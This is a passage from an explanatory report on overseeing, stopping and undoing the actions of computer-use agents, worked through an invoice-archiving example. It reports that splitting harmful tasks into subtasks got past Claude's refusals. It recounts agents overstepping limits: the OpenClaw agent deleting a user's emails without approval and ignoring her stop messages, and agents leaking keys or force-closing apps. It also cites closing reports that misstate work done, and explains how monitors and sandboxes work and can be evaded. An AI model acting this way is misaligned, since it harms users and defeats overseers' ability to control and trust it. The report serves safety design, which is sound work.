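To find the cause, the researchers selected 43 tasks that Claude had refused on its own but carried out as part of CoAct-1. The attack success rate was 27.9 percent when they gave Claude the original instructions again and 79.1 percent when they gave it the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks. Asking the model to infer the user's goal from the list and rewrite it as a single instruction did not lower the rate, which was 86.1 percent. Even with all the steps, Claude missed the danger it had usually recognized in the original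 request.

The size of the subtasks also affected how often the orchestrator refused. Out of 80 tasks, GPT-5 refused five when each subtask was limited to two GUI steps, and 15 when each could have up to 20. To assign a larger subtask, it had to describe a complete action, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, while a smaller subtask could be a harmless-looking instruction to type a username.

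In this experiment, Ding and colleagues tested CoAct-1 without its programmer, because coding agents receive no screenshots and most of the dangers in the benchmark appear on the screen. The rise from 73.0 to 92.7 percent is therefore evidence about splitting tasks, not about whether scripts are more dangerous than clicks. The experiment also used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is an old model by now. If the result bears on the choice between clicking and scripting, it is a reason not to judge clicks one by one. A monitor may need the user's original request as well as the list of actions.

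Readable code helps oversight only if a person or a model reads it. In the benchmark's tasks where a software project contained malicious code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus read the project's introductory file and ran the setup scripts it recommended without opening any of them first. Opus did inspect some suspicious scripts that arrived as email attachments and recognized them as malicious.

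### Plans and closing reports

If a clicking agent shows its plan before acting, a reviewer can see some of what it will do in advance, as with a script. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the intended workflow before consequential steps begin. For the invoices, the agent could list its cut-off date, the number of invoices it found and the message it plans to send. A lay user could check these much more easily than the code of `old_invoices`.

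In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an interface that keeps a GUI agent's plan visible and editable while the agent works. Users can rewrite the remaining steps, give instructions in plain language or mark the correct target on a screenshot. If the agent gets stuck and changes its plan, the interface shows the change. In an early trial with six people, most found it hard to tell whether an agent was making progress when repeated actions changed little on the screen. All six found marks on a screenshot more precise than words for correcting a position.

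The researchers then ran 38 difficult tasks without human help, and 26 did not fully succeed. When experts intervened, about twice per task on average, 23 of the 26 improved, and 17 of those succeeded completely. This shows that visible plans can help experts repair a run. Because the tasks had already failed, the experiment didn't test whether ordinary users would notice the problem in time.

A plan is also weaker evidence than a script because the agent can depart from it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. These departures were not associated with later human corrections, so many were probably sensible adjustments. But someone who approves a plan has still not approved the exact actions that follow.

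Closing reports leave out even more. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims about them. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them.

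A script can make it easier to check an agent's report against the record, though a reviewer still has to do the checking. If the agent claims that it emailed every owner, the reviewer can look for a command that sends mail and for errors in its output. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface that displays a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and highlights errors in red. One user opened the highlighted errors to find out why the agent hadn't produced a web page. He found that it had finished its research but couldn't save the results without permission to write files. Clicking the wrong invoice, by contrast, would usually produce no error message for an interface to highlight.

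Showing reviewers more of an agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily make them review its work more closely. Among the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some used the reasoning that agents displayed and others didn't, and some found it hard to use. They tended to supervise an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

### Summaries and system logs

When an organization runs thousands of agent sessions, people can't read every screenshot or script. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach, in which a language model summarizes the activity in two stages. The model first reduces each exchange with the agent, which may include many screenshots, to a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). It then combines these summaries, usually from a single customer, into a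 report on the overall pattern. The report rates possible harms and cites representative exchanges so that a human reviewer can check the originals.

The second stage is especially useful for clicks. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Only the pattern across many exchanges reveals the fraud. The model can also flag harms that its instructions don't mention, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

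Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. Allowing for minor defects, they judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to assess harm. The second-stage reports were harder to score because they involve broader inferences. The system looks for customers who have already misused the computer-use feature. It could help uncover an organized spam campaign, but it wouldn't stop an honest office's agent from emailing the wrong people.

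System logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account or on what the screen shows, but their volume makes them hard to review. Wu and colleagues recorded the system calls of each shell command and found that a typical record was 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine activity such as loading program components. Their system, Caper, reduced this to a 0.9-kilobyte effects report that lists file changes, access to passwords, attempted network connections and printed output.

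Caper first runs a command with the network switched off in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It then gives an AI reviewer a report of the command's effects before they extend outside the sandbox. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. The report let the reviewer distinguish commands with identical text. On the 102 dangerous tasks and their safe twins, adding the report lowered harmful outcomes from 17.6 to 7.8 percent and unnecessary blocks from 61.8 to 1.0 percent.

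This method can miss most of what a script does. With the network off, the invoice script would move one invoice, fail to send its first email and probably stop, so the effects report would list one moved file instead of 240. To observe the whole job, the sandbox would need a substitute mail server that accepts messages without delivering them, similar to the recording proxy that Wu and colleagues suggest for network traffic. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox or postpone its harmful actions.

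Caper covers only shell commands, but an operating-system log can also record what happens when an agent clicks. If the document program stores invoices on the same computer, the log will show that it moved a file, whether the agent pressed "Archive" or ran a script. Linking that change to a particular click may be harder, because an open application reads and writes many files on its own. If the program runs on a website, the local log may show little more than an encrypted connection, and the office will need the website's records.

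A complete log of 240 emails lets an office see who received them, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending them. Developers document such records more often than ways to stop an agent's actions or recover from its mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, technical documents and policy sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop an action, and only two explained how to recover from a mistake. Some systems may have controls that their public documents don't describe, but a user who has only those documents can't count on them.

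## Batch side effects and the time left to stop them

The office's chance of stopping the invoice job before the last email goes out depends largely on how much the agent does between observations. The direct script makes all 240 moves and sends all 240 emails between two observations. An agent that clicks one action at a time gets a new screenshot after every click, and each screenshot gives the agent or a person a chance to notice a mistake.

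Agents that work through the screen also give up some of these chances when they batch their actions. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 108 long desktop tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. When Claude Opus 4.8 could take only one action per response, it averaged 190.5 actions per task, with a new observation after each. When it could batch them, it averaged 481.8 actions but only 103 observations, or nearly five actions per observation. It completed slightly more tasks with batching, 20.6 percent compared with 18.5. A new observation doesn't guarantee a correction. In an analysis of how several models spent their effort, every model spent less than 7 percent on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

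### Independent and correlated errors

Suppose an agent that clicks has a 1 percent chance of mishandling each invoice, and a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next no more likely. Such errors are independent. The expected number of errors, meaning the average over many such jobs, is 240 × 0.01 = 2.4. The chance of at least one is:

```
1 − 0.99^240 = 0.91
```

A script's errors tend to be correlated, because the same few lines handle every invoice. Suppose the script has a 2 percent chance of containing a bug that affects all 240 invoices. The expected number of errors is then 0.02 × 240 = 4.8, twice as many as with clicking, but 98 percent of the time there are none.

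| | Clicking, independent errors | Script, one shared bug |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Chance of no errors | 9% | 98% |
| Chance of more than ten errors | Less than 0.01% | 2% |

Which risk is worse depends on how much harm an error does. If the office can fix a misfiled invoice in a minute, it may prefer a script that is nearly always perfect to an agent that leaves two or three mistakes to find after most runs. If a wrong email would reveal one client's prices to another, a 2 percent chance of sending 240 of them may be unacceptable.

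In practice, both clicking and scripting can produce correlated or isolated errors. An agent that clicks can misread the cut-off date at the start and then archive the wrong invoices all afternoon, while a script can fail on a single invoice because the owner's address no longer exists. Errors become correlated when many actions depend on one decision, which is more common with scripts.

Control theory offers another way to describe the difference. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* contrasts closed-loop systems, which use the result of one action to correct the next, with open-loop systems, which don't and therefore can't correct themselves. The three-line invoice script is open-loop with respect to its results, since a badly archived first invoice doesn't change how it handles the second. However, a programmer or an agent can add a check inside the loop:

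```
for invoice in old_invoices("/shared/invoices"):
    move(invoice, "/shared/archive")
    if not exists("/shared/archive/" + invoice.name):
        stop("Could not archive " + invoice.name)
    send_email(invoice.owner, "Archived: " + invoice.name)
```

The computer performs this check 240 times without slowing the job much, and a failed move now stops the run before the owner gets a false message. But the check covers only the failure its author thought of, so it would pass an invoice that was archived two years too early.

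### Dry runs, small first batches and caps

The office can easily expose a bug that affects every invoice by running the script on one invoice and checking the result. If the script behaves the same way each time, that one test covers the other 239. But if an agent that clicks makes independent errors, the office should still expect 2.39 errors on the remaining 239 invoices after a correct first one.

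Small tests are much weaker against a bug that affects only a few files. If the script mishandles three of the 240 invoices, a random test of ten will miss all three with this probability:

```
(230/240) × (229/239) × (228/238) = 0.88
```

The test therefore has only about a 12 percent chance of finding the bug, and the office would have to test 151 invoices to raise that to 95 percent. It would do better to choose the test files deliberately, for example an invoice with an apostrophe in its name, one with two owners and one with no owner.

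A dry run is a run that reports what a script would change without changing it. For the invoices, it could replace the lines that move files and send emails with one that prints a list:

```
for invoice in old_invoices("/shared/invoices"):
    print("Would archive", invoice.name, "and email", invoice.owner)
```

A dry run covers all 240 invoices, including the three odd ones, and would reveal a cut-off date of two months instead of two years. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends that harnesses require a dry run and a person's approval before any destructive command, however confident the model is. But someone has to read the list closely enough to spot a wrong entry. A dry run also can't reveal a fault in the lines of the script it skips, or a mail server that rejects messages after the hundredth. And if colleagues add invoices before the real run, the script may archive files that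 were never on the list. Saving the approved list and processing only those files would prevent this.

A small first batch tests the real operations, at the price of real effects. If the office archives ten invoices, checks them and continues only if they are right, a bug that affects every invoice does ten invoices' worth of damage instead of 240. The expected number of errors falls from 4.8 to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. That assumes the reviewer always recognizes the bug. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39 percent of silent defects, and at that rate the expected number would be:

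```
0.02 × (0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 240) = 3.0
```

The first batch then prevents little more than a third of the expected errors, so its value depends heavily on the check that follows it.

A cap limits the number of changes a script can make. If the office expects about 240 invoices, the script can count them first and exit before changing any if there are more than 300. This would catch a faulty cut-off date that selected 3,000 invoices, but not a run that sent the wrong message to the right 240 people. A cap that counts changes during the run is weaker, because the script will already have moved 300 invoices when it stops.

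Agents that click can use some of these safeguards too. They can pause after ten invoices, and the harness can limit their clicks. A dry run is harder, because pressing a button usually takes effect immediately unless the application offers a preview. Neither approach is safe from faults that appear only at full scale. For example, a test of ten emails won't reveal that the full batch exceeds a mail provider's daily limit.

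### How much happens before a stop

The number of effects that occur before someone stops a faulty run is:

```
effects before a stop = the smaller of N and rate × (time to notice + time to react)
```

N is the number of effects the run would have if nobody stopped it. The time to react is measured from the first wrong effect until the run actually stops. The table applies the formula to the invoice job, assuming the run is wrong from the start. The rates come from the earlier assumptions that clicking takes 24 minutes, a GUI-driving script takes 72 seconds, and a direct script takes half a second.

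| Way of acting | Invoices per second | Changed after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.17 | About 2 | 10 | 100 |
| GUI-driving script | 3.3 | 33 | 200 | 240 |
| Direct script | 480 | 240 | 240 | 240 |

Clicking gives a watchful person a large advantage, which grows with the size of the job. With 24,000 invoices, ten seconds of clicking would still change about two, while the direct script would change 4,800. But in the 240-invoice job, someone who starts the agent and goes to lunch gets no benefit from the slower method, because clicking changes every invoice within 24 minutes.

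A script can be slowed down to give a person time to stop it. If the person needs ten seconds to notice a problem and react, a one-second pause after each invoice limits the damage to ten invoices. The job then takes about four minutes, still six times faster than clicking. The script should also print each invoice's name and recipient as it goes, because otherwise the person has nothing to watch.

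### Ways to stop an agent

Grabbing the mouse doesn't necessarily stop a runaway agent. When a harness or script clicks at given coordinates, it first moves the pointer there from wherever the person left it. If the person has opened another window in the meantime, the click may land on something new. PyAutoGUI's fail-safe, the screen-corner stop, makes grabbing the mouse more useful. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to keep the fail-safe on, which is sensible because the model's code could turn it off. The fail-safe doesn't stop a direct script, which never calls the library.

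A dedicated key is more reliable. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that in Claude Code on a Mac, pressing Esc anywhere, or Ctrl+C in the terminal, aborts Claude's current action on the screen and returns control to the user. A notification reminds the user about Esc the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. Claude Code also intercepts the Esc key press so that malicious text on the screen can't use it to dismiss a dialog box. However, while Claude works, Claude Code hides all applications except the terminal and those the user has approved. This keeps Claude away from the hidden applications, but the user could also be slower to notice an effect in one of them, such as a flood of replies in a mail program.

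Automatic limits don't depend on anyone watching, but some won't stop a script in time. OpenAI's sample loop stops if the model's twentieth response still contains an action request, so it carries out the actions in at most 19 responses. At one click per response, an agent would get through six invoices and select the seventh, while an agent that wrote scripts could finish the whole job in its first response. A ten-second time limit would stop the GUI-driving script after about 33 invoices but would never affect the direct script. For scripts, a limit on emails sent or files moved is more useful than a limit on responses or seconds.

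The most forceful option is to kill the process, which means having the operating system end the running program. Any other programs the script started, known as its child processes, can keep running after it ends. If the invoice script launched a separate mail program, emails may continue to go out until someone ends that program too or shuts down the whole virtual machine. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a user who wants to end a background process must ask the OpenClaw agent to run a separate kill command, which is awkward if the agent is what has gone wrong.

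### What a stop leaves behind

Even a prompt stop can leave an invoice half processed. The agent that clicks presses "Notify owner" before "Archive". If someone stops it between the two, the owner has received a message about an invoice that is still in the list, and the next run will send a second message. If the clicks are evenly spaced, about a third of the possible moments to stop fall in this gap. Stopping a direct script can leave an invoice archived with no email sent, and the next run won't correct this because the invoice is no longer in the folder it searches.

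A script can avoid most half-finished invoices by checking for a stop request only between invoices, so that it finishes the current one before stopping. It can also record each completed step so that a later run can resume in the right place. Neither measure prevents a half-finished invoice if someone kills the process or the computer loses power during a step, but the record narrows down which invoice to inspect.

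Some effects continue after the agent and all its programs have ended. Once the mail server has accepted 240 messages, it can deliver them without the script. Whoever runs the server then has to stop them, and can do so only while the messages are still waiting. Likewise, closing the browser doesn't withdraw a request that a website has already accepted from a click. An agent can also schedule a nightly job, with a shell command or by ticking a box in a scheduling program, and ending the session won't remove it.

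### The OpenClaw inbox

A case from February 2026 shows that a small test and a stop command can both fail. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway, using shell commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old."

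At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a later message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

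The number of emails Yue lost is uncertain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, reports that hundreds were deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, though Yue's messages describe completed deletions. For comparison, an agent that took six seconds per email would have deleted about 30 in the three minutes between her first and last messages.

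Yue had already tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it followed her instructions. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material, and her instruction to wait was lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called this a "rookie mistake". But a larger test inbox would have revealed the fault only if it had also triggered compaction. A harness that itself blocked deletions until she approved them would not have depended on her instruction staying in the conversation.

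The speed of scripts doesn't fully explain why she couldn't stop the agent. The agent issued a series of commands, not one long script, so it had observation points between them. The weakness seems to have been in how OpenClaw handled her messages. Version 2026.2.24, which followed the incident, added "stop openclaw" and several similar phrases as stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). It also accepted punctuation after them and treated "do not do that" as a command to stop. This suggests that the earlier software passed at least some of her messages to the model as ordinary conversation. An agent that clicked could have ignored them in the same way.

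The wording of all three of her stop messages now works, but only as the entire message. OpenClaw does not list "Please stop deleting my email" as a stop phrase. By default, any other message sent during a run takes effect at the next "model boundary", which presumably means the next time the software calls the model. That may be a few seconds away for an agent that clicks, but if the agent has just started a script, it may not come until the script has finished. Users can change the setting so that any new message aborts the current run, or so that messages wait until the run is over.

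### Unwanted effects from agents that use the screen

Agents that work through the mouse and keyboard also cause unwanted effects, sometimes large ones. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They designed 90 desktop tasks, each with one of three kinds of trap: a harmful detail the agent would find along the way, an ambiguous request, or a goal that was contradictory or impossible. Nine models attempted the tasks by mouse and keyboard, with up to 15 steps per task.

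On average, the models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 percent of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3 percent. Telling the models to consider safety and context reduced the first figure to 65.2 percent, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting reduced it to 61.4 percent. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behavior, so these figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also old now.

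Two of the tasks show that a GUI-based action format gives little protection against batch effects. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. In the other, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk that the computer uses as extra memory. When agents failed to create one through the GUI, they turned to terminal commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. In other impossible tasks, working in steps gave the agent time to notice the problem. Some agents opened an image and selected the crop tool before noting that the requested dimensions were negative, though they sometimes continued anyway.

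Yuan and colleagues found unwanted effects in longer and more ordinary work. For some of their 108 tasks, they added checks for side effects that the task score might miss, such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and background processes left running. One agent uploaded a software project to a shared server along with a secret access key. Another saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The researchers don't give an overall rate for such cases.

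Some of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 included risky behavior. The agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 runs (33 percent), for example by changing system settings or calling a website's hidden functions. They forced an application to close in 23 runs. In one of these, the agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

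The agents could open a terminal and often did, so this is not evidence about clicking alone. It also doesn't show that agents that script more cause more trouble. By the researchers' classification, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files and program interfaces in 78 percent of its work, while Opus 4.7 divided its work evenly between these and the GUI. But GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 runs, compared with 45 for Opus 4.7. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether more scripting leads to more trouble.

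The two models also made different mistakes when both were asked to add approved purchases to a workbook while new messages kept changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one approval.

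## Undoing what an agent has done

When a person or an agent deletes a file in a file manager, the computer usually moves it to a recycle bin, where it stays until someone empties the bin. Deleting the file with a shell command usually skips the bin. On many Linux desktops, either of these commands makes an invoice disappear from its folder, but only the second leaves an easy way to get it back:

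```
rm invoice-0417.pdf           # deletes the file
gio trash invoice-0417.pdf    # moves it to the trash
```

An agent that scripts can keep deleted files recoverable if it picks the right command, while one that clicks can still delete them permanently. In Windows, pressing Shift+Delete skips the recycle bin. Deleting a file from a network folder, where an office might keep its invoices, usually skips it too.

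In other cases, scripts have the better way back. A script can group its changes to a database into a transaction, which stays provisional until the script commits it:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'archived' WHERE issued < '2024-12-05';
SELECT count(*) FROM invoices WHERE status = 'archived';
ROLLBACK;    -- or COMMIT, if the count is right
```

`ROLLBACK` returns every row to its earlier value, whether the update changed 240 rows or 24,000. Git, a version control system, can similarly restore the last recorded version of a set of files with one command, but no equivalent command reverses a click on "Send".

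Whether someone can reverse an agent's action depends on the action's effect and on the available ways to undo it, which differ between clicking and scripting. A user can usually press Ctrl+Z to reverse a change made inside a word processor, but a script that edits the same document on disk adds nothing to the program's undo history.

Agents sometimes do damage that cannot be undone. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents, mostly coding agents, misusing their access to files. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was clear, 40 percent were unrecoverable, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair, for instance with Git. People are more likely to report a painful loss than a quick repair, so these figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent.

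### Five classes of reversibility

A harness can treat actions differently depending on how hard they are to undo. Waghmare and Sufi proposed five classes for this purpose in *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026). The last column gives examples from the invoice job.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | List the old invoices |
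| R1, restorable | Exact return to the earlier state | Act, then notify | Move an invoice within the office's own folders |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Order printed copies that the office can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access to the folder |
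| R4, irreversible | No recall or adequate compensation | Never act autonomously | Email an invoice to a client |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or whoever it acts for can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a list of the moved invoices would not be enough if the agent had no permission to put files back in the original folder.

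The third condition leads to a separate rule for disclosure. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message, because no backup can change what the recipient knows. But if a notification is incidental to another change, the class depends on how recoverable that change is. Suppose the document program emailed each client when someone pressed "Archive". The click could count as R1, while a script's explicit `send_email` line would be R4, even though the client would receive the same message. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

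An action takes the class of its most serious effect. The direct invoice script is therefore R4 if the owners are outsiders, even though half of its effects are simple file moves. With separate clicks, a harness could let the agent archive invoices freely and require a person's approval only for the emails, but it would have to identify the button at each pair of coordinates. Splitting the script into one call for the moves and another for the emails would give the same separation.

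### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. AI helped draft and audit the labels, and the human check was weak. Sufi rated 148 tools and matched the draft label for only 75. His review was not independent, because for 139 of the 148 he approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed.

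The disagreement was greatest in R1, where the suggested policy lets an agent act without asking. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools with that draft label and kept only one in R1. He moved the rest to higher classes, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A deployment that relied on the draft labels would let agents use those 30 tools without asking, even though Sufi judged their effects harder to undo.

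The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, to see where different policies would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their policy would have paused at all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have paused at 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their policy would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, both about 1.6 times per run.

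All 11 additional catches depend on how the policy treats web visits. Once an agent has read data, the policy treats any visit to an unapproved address as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data out. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the policy caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the action when asked.

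### When undoing erases a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier state can destroy legitimate changes that someone has made since. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and in some cases another person then edited the same file. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
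|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. The results were the same for all four text formats tested.

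Git had a similar problem. After the agent made an ordinary commit (a recorded version of the project), the command to go back one commit restored the earlier state. But if a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, going back restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. The researchers had labeled the commit tool R1 without mentioning that exception.

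In the SQLite database, the agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the colleague's row. `ROLLBACK` could not undo row updates made with a tool that committed each one before returning a result. Those updates could be reversed by saving the old value first and writing it back only if nobody had changed the row since.

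Recovering from a click can be just as unpredictable. The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it through the browser. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved a local copy after every change, the draft came back in every browser. An agent that closes a tab usually can't tell from a screenshot whether the draft will come back. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show how undoing can fail but not how often.

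*EvoUndo* (2026) tested the problem of later changes on a larger scale, but the changes were to an agent's own harness rather than a user's files. Each of the 300 tasks required undoing one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because it also removed the later change. Recovery programs written by a language model succeeded in 81.0 percent of tasks when the two changes affected different parts of the harness and in 43.7 percent when they affected the same part.

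### What Claude Code can rewind

Claude Code can undo many of its own edits through a feature called checkpointing. Each prompt from the user creates a checkpoint. Before Claude changes a file with one of its editing tools, Claude Code saves a copy. The user can later pick an earlier prompt from a menu and restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

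Checkpointing doesn't track changes that Claude makes through the shell. If Claude corrects a date in a settings file with its editing tool, the user can rewind the change, but usually not if Claude makes the same correction with the shell command `sed -i`. The one exception, according to Anthropic's guide for developers, is a file that an editing tool has already modified in the main conversation. A saved copy of that file exists, so rewinding can undo the shell command's change as well.

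The direct invoice script isn't protected in this way because it moves the files through the shell. Clicking "Archive" in the document program wouldn't be protected either, because the click doesn't go through Claude's editing tools. Rewinding also skips certain linked files and most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that Claude starts. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control.

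Another coding agent, OpenDev, fills part of the gap with Git snapshots. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains that OpenDev logs each edit made with its tools, but this log misses the side effects of shell commands. OpenDev therefore also snapshots the project folder at every step that modifies files. It keeps these snapshots in a separate store so they don't clutter the user's version history.

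In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use a similar distinction to decide what needs review. Their harness saves a file's old contents before each edit and lets the agent edit without asking. It can't undo shell commands, so by default an AI reviewer examines every one, and a person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. But the harness allows some irreversible actions without review, such as sending code to a server that a person approved in advance.

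### Snapshots, overlays and forked desktops

A snapshot records a state, not the actions that led to it, so it can reverse clicks and scripts equally well. Copying a whole disk before every action would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write, in which the snapshot and the live version share their data until one of them changes, and the computer copies only the parts that differ. An overlay applies the same idea to a set of files. The agent's changes go into a separate layer on top of the originals, and discarding that layer removes the changes.

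An overlay with a single layer can't undo just one of the agent's commands, because it combines the effects of all of them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that takes a snapshot after each command and holds all of the agent's file changes in a staging area. The original files don't change until the user commits the changes, which the agent can't do. Git offers less protection because it misses files outside the project and files it is set to ignore, and an agent can delete its history folder.

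The researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With ordinary file access, Claude Code did the damage in ten cases and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command. In eight cases it noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot without being told to look for problems. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of a source folder, but the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to spot than in a large one. The model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no longer current.

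File snapshots cover less of the computer than their users might expect. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's working folder but not empty subfolders or most file permissions. Rewinding also does not undo network requests or changes to outside services.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) goes further by forking a whole running desktop, which means copying its open windows, files and programs' memory. The agent works in the copy while the person carries on in the original. The system then discards the copy, replaces the original with it or merges selected changes. Discarding the copy can undo an agent's clicks across several applications, even if none of them has an undo button. If the agent and the person have both changed the same file, a preset rule or a person has to settle the conflict. With copy-on-write, which duplicates data only when it changes,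 agents finished their tasks up to 1.9 times faster than when the researchers cloned a virtual machine for each fork.

Emails and payments still can't be undone. When Huang and colleagues' system forks a desktop, it closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't safely treat both copies as the same client. The researchers suggest restricting the copy's network access or holding its outgoing actions until someone approves them. For the invoice job, the agent could then archive everything and prepare all 240 emails in the copy, and a person could check the result before any email was sent.

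### Compensation and repeated effects

Compensation offsets an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. It compares compensation to the saga, a technique database researchers described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step to run if the job is abandoned.

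Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has acted, a more capable model can't avoid the work of compensating for those actions. The amount of work depends on what the agent has already done, so developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the order of the steps, for instance by leaving irreversible steps until last.

They classify a sent email as compensable, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify one sent to outsiders as irreversible. The better label depends on what was wrong with the message. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong archive date, but not if it revealed one client's prices to another.

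An agent trying to recover from an error can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. If a mail service accepts a message but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees an error and may send the message again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault in 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one in which the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs, but in those pairs they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time.

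When agents simply retried, they duplicated an outside effect in 53.3 percent of trials. A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. It eliminated duplicates in the three workflows where the server supported it, but most servers in the test didn't, so the overall rate fell only to 45.4 percent. The main study used small Llama models, but the researchers also tested larger commercial models and found a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

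### Undoing through the screen

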